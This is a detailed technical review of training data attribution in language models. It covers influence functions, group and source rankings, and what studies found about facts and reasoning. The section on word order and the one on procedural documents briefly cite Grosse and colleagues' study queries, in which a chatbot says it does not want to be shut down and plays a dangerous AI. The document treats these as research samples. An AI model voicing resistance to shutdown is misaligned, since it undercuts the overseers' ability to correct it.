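The four ways a mean can favour a large source are derived from arithmetic, and none of the studies discussed here documents one of them affecting a real ranking. In Matlin and colleagues' result for social reasoning, by contrast, one of the smallest groups had the highest mean. Anyone who suspects one of these effects in a particular ranking has to test for it in that ranking.

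### Comparing totals with retraining

Totals fail badly in the two-group model, but they can be more accurate on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared group totals with actual retraining on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the task hard by grouping related examples, such as those with similar features or a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

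The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted magnitudes were much less accurate. Totals usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Koh and colleagues note that when one adds a group instead of removing it, the total tends to overestimate the effect.

Their theory shows how both results can arise. For a group made up of copies of a single example, they find that

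group removal effect ≈ group total / (1 − c)

where c is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that the group itself supplies. The approximation recalculates the curvature without the group but otherwise treats the loss as quadratic. In the two-group model it is exact. The large group supplies 0.9 of its curvature and the small one 0.5, so the formula multiplies their totals by 10 and 2 and gives the correct removal effects.

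The ranking still holds if this factor is similar for all the groups. The factor is largest when little of the other data points in the same direction, for instance when a website is the model's only source on a subject. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the factor varied so much that totals and removal effects were poorly correlated. In another artificial case, the two had opposite signs. They did not find out why totals match removal effects better in real datasets. Part of the reason may be that their groups varied a hundredfold in size, which makes it easier to get the order roughly right. The correlation also rose with the strength of the penalty on the parameters, as the two-group model predicts.

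Two of their case studies used natural groups. In the first, simple rules had labelled sentences according to whether a chemical causes a disease, and each group contained the sentences labelled by one rule. Ranking the rules by predicted influence gave the same order as retraining. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Size had a real effect here, at least partly because each rule gave only one of the two labels, so removing its sentences changed the balance between them. The second case study grouped sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them. Predicted influence had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining, and the number of pairs a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. Retraining without the 35,000 pairs from the most prolific worker confirmed the direction of the predicted effect.

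All these experiments used logistic regression, whose loss, unlike a neural network's, has a single minimum. The results show that totals can rank groups well, but totals may not do so for a language model.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes correcting each example's score separately before adding the scores together. The correction divides the score by 1 minus the share of the curvature that the example supplies. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it with logistic regression on images, emails and sounds, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The corrected totals were close to the actual effects of removal, whereas ordinary totals were typically too small. The correction mattered most when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

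However, the correction can't deal with redundancy inside a source. In a corpus of a million documents, one document of the large group supplies only a hundred-thousandth of the curvature in its direction. The correction would multiply its score by 1.00001, but the total needs to be ten times as large. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their method is accurate when different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which near-copies of a news story clearly don't.

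*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. The term is usually positive if the two examples affect the query in similar ways and negative if they affect it in opposite ways. When one removes a group of similar examples, the pair terms add to the total. When one adds such a group, the total changes sign but the pair terms do not, so they reduce the predicted benefit.

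They compared the method with retraining on groups of examples chosen to be similar, using six combinations of datasets and models. The largest model was ResNet-9, a small image network. The correlation between ordinary totals and retraining ranged from strong to almost zero, much worse than Koh and colleagues had found. Adding the pair terms improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. An older correction that accounts for how the parameters respond to a larger change in the data was unstable.

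The pair terms account for the curvature of the query loss, but not for the training curvature lost when the group is removed. This lost curvature causes the error in the two-group model, where the query loss is linear in the parameters, so the pair terms are zero and the totals remain 0.09 and 0.25.

Heo and colleagues also show what redundancy costs someone who selects data by score. They chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and repeated this for seven tasks:

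| How they chose the examples | Average over seven tasks | Maths word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence scores with pair terms | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing the highest-scoring examples did worse than choosing at random. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, small selections made by score alone came mostly from a few of the ten digits. Each example was useful by itself but added little to those already selected. The method with pair terms picks one example at a time and lowers the value of candidates that resemble earlier picks. This kept its selection about as varied as a random one.

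### Opposing documents within a group

A total can also hide disagreement between a group's documents, as with the history website whose pages on Warsaw and Kraków cancelled out. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) treats this geometrically. The influence formula predicts a shift in the parameters for each document, and the group's predicted shift is the sum of these, or their average multiplied by the number of documents. Groups with the same average shift can have very different spreads around it. For a single query, the paper's measure of spread is half the variance of the scores within the group.

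They tested three models: logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, a small network for handwritten digits, and ResNet9 on photographs. In all three, the total tended to be less accurate for groups whose scores had a higher variance. The variance is easy to calculate from the scores, so a high value can serve as a warning that a group's total may be unreliable.

They then split each group into two clusters of documents with similar gradients. The clusters' predicted shifts still add up to the group's shift, but the new method gives each one its own weight. It chooses the weights by taking into account the curvature that disappears with the removed documents. A simpler version, which gives the whole group a single weight, already predicted the changes in loss better than the ordinary total for all three models. Using two clusters improved the predictions further. These are the median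 values of R², a measure of how closely the predicted changes match the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Share of data removed | One weight for the whole group | One weight for each of two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet9, photographs | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

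In one group of digit images, the two clusters had largely opposite effects on the ten digits. Across 100 groups, the two clusters' effects were almost unrelated on average.

In the two-group model, even the version with a single weight gives the right answer, multiplying the large group's total by 10 and the small group's by 2. That makes it a promising correction for size, but the experiments don't test it on sources of different sizes. Choi and colleagues used groups of the same size in each comparison. They also drew the groups at random, so each resembled the dataset as a whole, unlike a website or a topic. They compared their predictions with the PBRF, the substitute for retraining that stays close to the finished model. Ordinary totals already ranked the random groups accurately, so the correction mainly improves the size of the estimates, which would matter more for setting payments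 than for ranking sources.

### Scoring a group directly

Some methods score a group without first scoring each document. Whether this solves the problem depends on the formula. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called Group Influence to decide how much of each kind of web text a model should see next. Its formula adds up the gradients of the documents in a group, then multiplies the sum by the inverse curvature and the query gradient. Multiplying each gradient first and then adding would give the same result, so Group Influence exactly equals the sum of the individual scores, although the paper argues that such a sum misses interactions between documents. Group Influence saves a lot of computation, but it would still give 0.09 and 0.25 in the two-group model.

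Group Influence was still useful for choosing a mix. Wang and colleagues sorted a large web dataset into 26 domains and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from each of ten mixes. A mix's total Group Influence had a correlation of 0.789 with its average benchmark score, but with only ten mixes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.95.

They then used the scores to set the mix during a training run of 1 trillion tokens. The model averaged 45.5 on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for the best earlier methods. Finding the mix took about a fifth of the computation needed by REGMIX, one of those methods. A second version, which fits a regression model to the scores of many candidate mixes, averaged 45.9.

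Two features of TiKMiX limit the harm from redundancy. Its objective rewards an even spread over the domains, so it can't select only the highest-scoring domain. It also remeasures the scores during training. In the two-group model, a group's score per document falls as training uses more of its documents, so a new measurement would shift the next batch toward the other group. The method therefore uses influence scores to decide what to add next, a purpose they suit. The correlation of 0.789 is not evidence that the same scores show what each domain contributed to a finished model.

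AirRep instead uses retraining to learn how groups of training examples affect a model. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on test examples. They used these results to train a small text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The encoder learned to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given test example.

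AirRep scores a group by taking a weighted average of the similarities between the query and each document in the group. A document's weight grows exponentially with the absolute value of its similarity, so irrelevant documents dilute the effect of a single relevant one much less than in a plain average. For four documents with similarities of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the plain average is 0.75 and the weighted average is 2.6.

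On four fine-tuning datasets that the encoder had not seen in training, the average rank correlation with retraining was:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original encoder, before training | 0.08 |
| LoGRA, the best gradient-based method tested | 0.18 |
| AirRep's trained encoder with plain averaging | 0.20 |
| AirRep with weighted averaging | 0.26 |

Adding the same kind of weighting to LoGRA or to the untrained encoder helped only slightly, so the gain depends on training the encoder and the weighting together. Once trained, AirRep was about 80 times as fast as LoGRA.

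These figures are for fine-tuning, and every group had the same number of examples, so they don't test how AirRep handles size. Its formula suggests it would ignore size almost entirely. The weights always add up to 1, so doubling a group by copying every document leaves its score unchanged. That is sensible if the copies teach the model nothing new. But a group of ten different useful documents can also get the same score as one of those documents alone. AirRep's score is therefore closer to a selective mean than to an estimate of what a whole source contributed.

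### Reducing the effect of size

Equal sample sizes stop the noise from differing between groups, but the samples must also be large enough to keep the noise small. With the rare high scores described above, the typical error of a group mean is about 3.2 for 100 documents and 0.32 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.1, a tenth of the true mean, would take about 100,000 documents per group. If a source has fewer documents than the target sample size, scoring all of them removes the sampling error from its mean, although errors in the scores remain.

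Every group mean should be reported with an interval, which can usually be computed by resampling the group's documents. This fails for the small source whose 100 sampled documents all score 0, because every resample also averages 0 and the interval has no width. The sample is compatible with up to 3% of the source's documents being important, and if those documents score 1,000, the true mean could be as high as 30. For such sources, the report should say that the sample is too small. When a group contains many pages from the same website, whole websites should be resampled, since similar pages tend to share the same errors.

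For repeated documents, the simplest check is to rank the sources twice. The first ranking counts each document once, which assumes the model learned nothing from repeats. The second multiplies each document's score by its number of exposures, which assumes every repeat had the full effect. In the earlier example, the edited source scores 2 and the web source 3 in the first ranking, but they score 10 and 3 in the second. Their order is uncertain because it depends on how much the model learned from the repeats. If a source leads in both rankings, uncertainty about repeats is unlikely to change which source comes first.

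The query mix and the damping need the same kind of comparison. One can report a separate mean for each type of query, or weight the types to reflect how people will use the model. For the damping, rescoring a smaller sample with a much lower and a much higher value is enough. If a source moves up sharply with strong damping, its rank probably comes from common directions.

A ranking should also report the mean, the total scaled to the real size of the source, the enrichment ratio and the spread of the scores together. A high mean with a low total suggests a small source that would be worth expanding, while a high total with a low mean suggests a large source with many weakly helpful documents, or with useful documents that can replace one another. If the documents can replace one another, the total probably understates what the source contributed.

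Only a removal test can settle that question. A useful version trains a small model once with the full data, once without half of a source, and once without the whole source. If the documents acted independently, removing the whole source would have twice the effect of removing half. In the two-group model, removing the whole group has 11 times the effect of removing half for the large group, and 3 times for the small one. Ratios well above 2 show that the documents are redundant and that the sum of their scores understates the effect of removing the source. Each test needs repeated runs, because removing half of a redundant source may have less effect than changing the random seed.

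## What published rankings have found about facts and reasoning

Because retraining takes so much compute, the best-known findings about facts and reasoning come from reading the top-ranked documents, comparing scores between queries and, in one study, taking a single extra training step. This evidence shows which documents score highly, but it does not by itself show that the model learned a behaviour from them.

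### How widely influence is spread

The oldest of these findings date from 2023, when Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from simple facts to code and role-play. Even the largest was far smaller than the best models of that time, so the results may not hold for current models.

Influence was uneven, but no single document dominated it. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, so very high scores were rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For three of eight queries, the fitted curve had infinite variance, which means one document can determine the average of a large sample.

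In the scaling used by Grosse and colleagues, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the completion by e, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in probability of about 11%, were rare, and none of the eight queries had a document above 1. They conclude that the models learned these completions from many documents together. Redundancy may explain part of this result, since each copy of a repeated page gets a low score.

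A check on memorised text used six famous passages as queries, and the top documents always contained the passage. A page with the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 for a continuation of the speech. But the top page for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, which quotes the line in full, scored only 0.009. Perhaps the model had seen the line so often that one more copy would hardly matter. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document's content played no part.

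### Shared words and word order

The top documents for the smallest model, which had 810 million parameters, often shared little with the query except a few words. One query was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and wanted to continue existing. The smallest model's top documents for this query included a news story about a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". The top documents for the 52-billion-parameter model included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

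Other queries showed the same change with size. For a word problem about selling clips, the small model's list included a legal text about clips on an elevator, while the large model's included worked mathematics. In the smallest model, English documents had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two queries, but their influence grew with model size. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's top documents often contained the answer.

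These comparisons rely on people judging how a document relates to a query. Grosse and colleagues also skipped some top documents when choosing examples, including several that just repeated a word such as "add". Crowdworkers they asked to assess the top documents for seven queries found most of them relevant.

Rankings also depend on which layers are scored. When the researchers scored only the lowest or highest layers of the 52-billion-parameter model for a query about inflation, the top documents repeated the phrase "consumer price index". Scoring only the middle layers turned up a general text about economic statistics. Scoring only the last layer to save computation would probably favour documents that share wording with the query.

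Even for the largest model, documents' scores depended heavily on word order. The researchers tested this with documents they wrote about invented facts. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name scored highly in many wordings. Putting the name first greatly reduced the score. Deleting the office from these reversed sentences made no further difference, so the remaining score came from the name alone.

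The same effect appeared in translation. A document with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

A page that says "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" may therefore score poorly for the query "The capital of Poland is", even though it states the answer. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words it has read and its upper layers represent the words it is about to predict, so what it learns about a name in one role doesn't carry over to the other. They add that full training might connect the two word orders in ways the scores don't measure.

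### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

In a study presented at ICLR 2025, Chang and colleagues measured how often the documents that state a fact are also the ones that influence a model's prediction of that fact. They used an 8-billion-parameter model trained with two passes over 160 billion tokens of text.

They measured influence with the extra training step described earlier. They took this step separately for each of the top ten passages, starting from the finished model each time, and then averaged the changes in probability over passages and queries.

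The gap that they found in the full corpus also appears in their search of Wikipedia sentences, for which a dataset already records which sentences state each fact:

| Sentences chosen by | Average reciprocal rank of the first correct sentence | Queries with a correct sentence in the top ten | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own labels | – | – | 0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
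| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |

TrackStar found far fewer correct sentences than the two search methods, but the sentences it selected raised the probability about twice as much as BM25's did. They also raised it more than the sentences labelled as stating the fact did. In the full corpus, BM25 found a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of queries and TrackStar for 51.5%.

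The test favours gradient methods to some extent, because TrackStar takes its gradients from the same finished model, and those gradients predict the effect of a small training step. A good result therefore shows that TrackStar's compression and corrections preserved this information, but not that the model originally learned the answer from those passages.

Chang and colleagues also looked at facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages. Nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages for these facts stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, where the model may be guessing from a name.

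For facts with more than 10,000 such passages, fewer of the top passages stated the fact or matched a name. Some of these queries were badly formed, such as "City is located in the following country", and others may concern facts that the model learned so early that they left no large gradients. The researchers used a language model to decide whether a passage stated a fact, and about one in eight of its decisions proved wrong when checked by hand.

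As models grew and training went on, the passages that influenced a prediction more closely matched the passages that stated the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such passages. Another possible reason is that the larger models had learned more of the facts. If a model never learned a fact, the pages that state it can't explain its prediction, so the ranking for that prediction must consist of partial matches and noise.

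### Documents that show how to solve a problem

Ruis and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked whether models reason by retrieving answers from their training data or by applying a general method. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model.

The reasoning questions came from three tasks: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Both models did the slope questions, the smaller one also did arithmetic, and the larger one also did equations. The researchers used only tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time. They chose the factual questions so that the model got half right and half wrong.

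The researchers first searched for the answers in the top 500 documents (0.01%) of each ranking. The answer appeared for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, it appeared for two of the smaller model's 40 and none of the larger model's. (The paper's text gives 7.4% for the smaller model, but two out of 40 is 5%.) For both of those reasoning questions, the documents gave the answers to the separate steps rather than the whole solution.

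The larger model's lower figure for facts seems to contradict the trend Chang and colleagues found. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models.

The researchers then compared whole rankings by correlating each pair of queries' scores across all 5 million documents. Pairs of factual questions had an average correlation of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. Pairs of slope questions averaged 0.32 in the smaller model, and pairs of linear equation questions averaged 0.16 in the larger one.

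To judge whether these correlations were unusual, they compared them with the highest correlation between any query in the task and a query from outside it. Each task has 20 questions, which gives 190 pairs:

| Task | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation | Highest correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 (73%) | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 (63%) | 0.88 |
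| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 (44%) | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 (18%) | 0.95 |

The slope questions also had the clearest top documents. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues counted seven different documents with code for the calculation and 13 with equations for it. They conclude that the models learned procedures from documents like these and applied them to new numbers.

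They also compared sources by enrichment ratio. Among the top 50 documents for factual questions, a maths and trivia dataset had a ratio of 27 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one, and Wikipedia had ratios of 5 and 6. For reasoning questions, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had ratios of 50 and 62, and the maths and trivia dataset had 24 and 21. Code from other sources was about twice as common as expected in the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents for reasoning, but only half as common as expected for facts.

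Stack Exchange and code were also over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that make the worked solutions less likely, and the ratios there were almost identical. Both sources were over-represented for control questions that needed no reasoning, too. The ratios show that these sources strongly affect text of this kind, in both directions. They don't show whether a source's overall effect is helpful, so they aren't proof that Stack Exchange and code help models reason.

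### Did the models learn the procedure from these documents?

Procedural documents may rank high because the model learned the procedure from them, but there are other possible explanations, such as shared format. The models' solutions to two slope questions can be identical except for the numbers, so a document that supports the layout of one will also support that of the other.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Split a completion's gradient into t, the part that comes from the text two solutions share, and n, the part that depends on their particular numbers. If these parts are perpendicular, n has the same length for both solutions, and the documents' curvature-corrected gradients have no preferred direction, then

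correlation between the two rankings = |t|² / (|t|² + |n|²)

One pair of slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, which would make |t|² about eight times |n|². The formula is the same whether the shared text expresses a procedure or is just a standard way of setting out an answer.

Formatting clearly has some effect on the correlations. Two of the smaller model's slope solutions used the same steps and had the same answer, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was only 0.55. Two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

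Ruis and colleagues tried to rule out superficial similarity with ten reasoning controls per model. One control states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. In the smaller model, its document ranking correlated at 0.05 on average with those of the real slope questions. The controls' rankings correlated with each other at 0.06 on average in the smaller model and 0.10 in the larger one, though one pair reached 0.38. For linear equations, the researchers accept that superficial features explain most of the correlation.

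The controls do more to rule out the question's wording as an explanation for the scores than to rule out the answer's format. The scores measure a document's effect on the completion, and the control completions mostly repeat a number from the prompt, whereas the real ones set out a calculation line by line. A stricter control would keep the layout of a worked solution but replace the correct formula with a wrong one. If documents with the correct formula supported both versions equally, the procedure could not be what connects those documents to the completions.

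Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out than shared layout as the reason a document ranks highly. A JavaScript function that calculates a slope looks very different from a worked solution in English, so layout alone can't explain its rank, but both contain the word "slope" and names such as x1 and y2. When Ruis and colleagues used another language model to label the top 500 documents for the smaller model's slope questions, it applied the label "similar formatting" 4,675 times, mathematics that calculates the slope between two numbers 2,490 times, and code that does so 1,633 times. The labels are rough, and a document could receive several.

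The answers may be missing from the top 500 because the sample didn't contain them, or because they had little influence. The researchers searched part of the sample and found documents outside the top 500 that answered a step in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and linear equations, they found such documents for only three steps. The evidence that answers were available but had little influence therefore comes mainly from simple arithmetic.

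A low score is also least informative for simple sums. A web corpus contains 7 − 4 = 3 many times, so each copy is redundant, and the model probably learned it early. Chang and colleagues similarly found that fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact when the fact was very common. Some of the contrast between facts and reasoning could therefore come from how common the answers are. That can't explain all of it, because the height of Mount Everest is also common knowledge, and documents that state it ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for the smaller model.

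Grosse and colleagues recognised a similar weakness in their own argument. For replies in which a chatbot played a dangerous AI, the documents ranked highest for the largest model were mostly stories and articles about dangerous AIs, which suggested that the model was imitating them. They found no documents about complex planning, but if the model had learned to plan from a great many examples, no single one would have ranked highly.

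The scores may also be inaccurate. The rankings for the two Cohere models were almost unrelated, even though the models had the same training data. Across 36 shared prompts, the average correlation was 0.02, and the highest was 0.19, for a prompt about the capital of Belgium. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model relies on different documents. Noise could also explain the low correlations. For one question about slope, the larger model's top-ranked document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse. The high correlations between queries within one model don't show that its scores are accurate, because the rankings use the same document gradients and approximate curvature, and so share many of their errors.

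The researchers checked that their method finds examples that affect the model, but they did so on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which require arithmetic, then removed 2,000 examples and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy was 38% when they removed the highest-scoring examples and 57% when they removed examples at random. This is evidence that the scores identify examples that matter in fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether those examples taught the model a procedure for finding answers or the format for writing them, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

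The evidence for learned procedures is strongest for the slope questions, because the correlations were high in both models and the top documents explain the calculation in several formats. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic, and the researchers don't argue for learned procedures on linear equations.

### When in training a document matters

These rankings all describe the finished model, so they may miss documents that mattered only early in training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, instead measured how much each example moved the model towards its final parameters. For a training step that takes the parameters from θ_t to θ_(t+1), with final parameters θ*, the contribution is

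‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

Suppose a parameter is at 2 and will end at 5. A step to 3 reduces the squared distance from 9 to 4 and contributes 5. A step to 1 increases it from 9 to 16 and contributes −7. Nishida and colleagues use each example's gradient to divide a step among the examples in a batch. They estimate each example's contribution from saved checkpoints, so they don't need to repeat the training.

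They applied this to 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints. The runs included repeats with different starting values and data orders. For each interval between checkpoints, they took 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas and looked at which areas dominated the top and bottom 5%.

In the first half of training, science and computing texts made up much of the bottom group. Later they became more common at the top, and books and literature became more common at the bottom. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and repeated runs, although the change tended to come later in smaller models. Text that was hard for a fully trained model to predict contributed most in the middle of training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for most of the first half of training, at most about 1% of examples moved the parameters away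 from their final values, compared with 8–10% near the end.

The measure has no query, so it can't be used to identify which documents help with facts or with reasoning. The remaining distance to the final parameters is the sum of all later updates, so an example scores highly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as the rest of training. Literature may score highly early in training because it teaches general features of English that most later text also reinforces, but Nishida and colleagues don't test this explanation.

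The pattern often disappeared when they used ordinary queries, scoring the same examples by gradient similarity to held-out text from four subject areas. When the query was scientific text, scientific examples were strongly over-represented at the top of the ranking early in training, which is when they contributed least by the distance measure. The shift from literature to science is therefore compatible with scientific documents helping the model predict science from the start.

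The estimate is also least reliable for the early stage. For the smallest model, Nishida and colleagues found that its rank correlation with exact values was 0.59 from step 1,000 to step 2,000 and 0.95 after step 100,000. Their method of dividing up a step assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used to train the models. All the runs used closely related models trained on nearly the same data, so the order in which subjects matter could differ for a corpus such as Olmo 3's.

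## Testing whether high-ranked documents contain what the model learned from

A document may rank highly because the model learned the queried behaviour from it, or because it shares words, format or length with the query. Reading the document rarely shows which reason applies. Researchers therefore compare influence scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, check whether documents already known to be relevant rank highest, and rank the same documents with BM25 to see whether using gradients improves on word matching.

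### Predicting the results of retraining

*TRAK* (2023) introduced the standard measure for the first of these checks, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers train a new model on each of several random subsets of the training data and record how well each model does on a query. For each subset, they also add up its documents' influence scores on that query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' results, averaged over queries.

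Suppose four documents have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the query about Warsaw:

| Documents in the subset | Sum of scores | Probability of "Warsaw" after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8 | 60% |
| First and third | 6 | 40% |
| Second and fourth | 3 | 50% |
| Third and fourth | 1 | 10% |

The two orders differ only in the middle, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Multiplying every score by a hundred would not change this correlation, so a high LDS is not evidence that the scores are the right size.

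Li and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, with about 233,000 passages of Wikipedia text. They drew 100 random halves of the data and trained five models on each, 500 training runs in all:

| Method | LDS | Time to score the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
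| LoGRA | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, their own method | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |

LoGRA and the plain dot product used gradients compressed to the same size, so nearly all of LoGRA's advantage comes from the curvature correction. EK-FAC reached an LDS of only 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' fine-tuning test, which shows that LDS depends heavily on the set-up. Values from different studies are therefore not comparable.

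Chance also limits how high the LDS can go. Let S be the variance that the choice of subset causes in the results, N the variance between training runs on the same subset, and R the number of runs averaged per subset. Even perfect scores would then have an expected correlation of only about

√(S / (S + N/R))

If S and N are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.91 with five. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise.

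The LDS tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that documents with the same individual scores can combine in different ways, which the LDS doesn't distinguish. The LDS is also a poor test of source rankings, because a random half of the corpus contains about half of every large source. For a source with 10,000 documents, the number included typically varies by only about 50 from 5,000. No model is retrained with the whole source removed, so a method can have a high LDS and still predict the effects of removing groups of documents very poorly.

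The extra training step that Chang and colleagues used needs no retraining. Li and colleagues found that it ranked versions of gradient-based methods in much the same order as the LDS did. Their only method without gradients, which measures the similarity of internal representations, deviated most from this pattern, so the agreement is weaker support for using the extra step to compare influence functions with a gradient-free method such as BM25.

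### Known relevant documents and BM25

A recovery test starts from documents that someone has labelled as relevant, such as sentences that state a fact, and measures how many of them rank near the top. This is a valid test of search but an incomplete test of attribution, because a model can be trained on a relevant document without learning anything from it. BM25 illustrates the problem, since it returns the same list whether or not the model learned the fact.

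BM25 can nevertheless beat influence functions on a test that does involve the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. They had the models write sentences, ranked the training passages for each sentence, and took one training step on the top passages. These are the average changes in the sentence's probability, as a percentage of its original value:

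| Ranking | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top passage | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO, their own method | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO trains the finished model a few steps towards the sentence and, separately, a few steps away from it. It then ranks passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models.

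On Wikipedia, TrackStar hardly did better than random, whereas Chang and colleagues had found that it did much better than BM25. Chang and colleagues measured increases in the probability of a short answer, while Berdoz and colleagues counted increases and decreases alike and used whole sentences. A passage that shares many words with a sentence can change the probability of all of them. Berdoz and colleagues also ran TrackStar without the query-based part of its curvature correction. There were only 25 Wikipedia queries, so the results don't establish which ranking is better in general, but they show that which one does better depends on the kind of query.

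### Filtering out a property and retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that closes the gap in recovery tests. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without sentences that had a certain property, then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. This is some evidence that the first model needed the removed sentences to answer those queries, so a good ranking should put those sentences near the top.

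The properties were four features of English grammar and a set of facts. Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The models trained on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion or 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus. The largest model had 356 million parameters.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, because few of the facts occurred often enough in their part of Common Corpus. They used only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. A model had learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question. These are the results for the 5.6-billion-token models and the Wikipedia models:

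| Property | Example (correct / incorrect) | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Negative polarity items, such as "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
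| *Wh*-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | – | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 |

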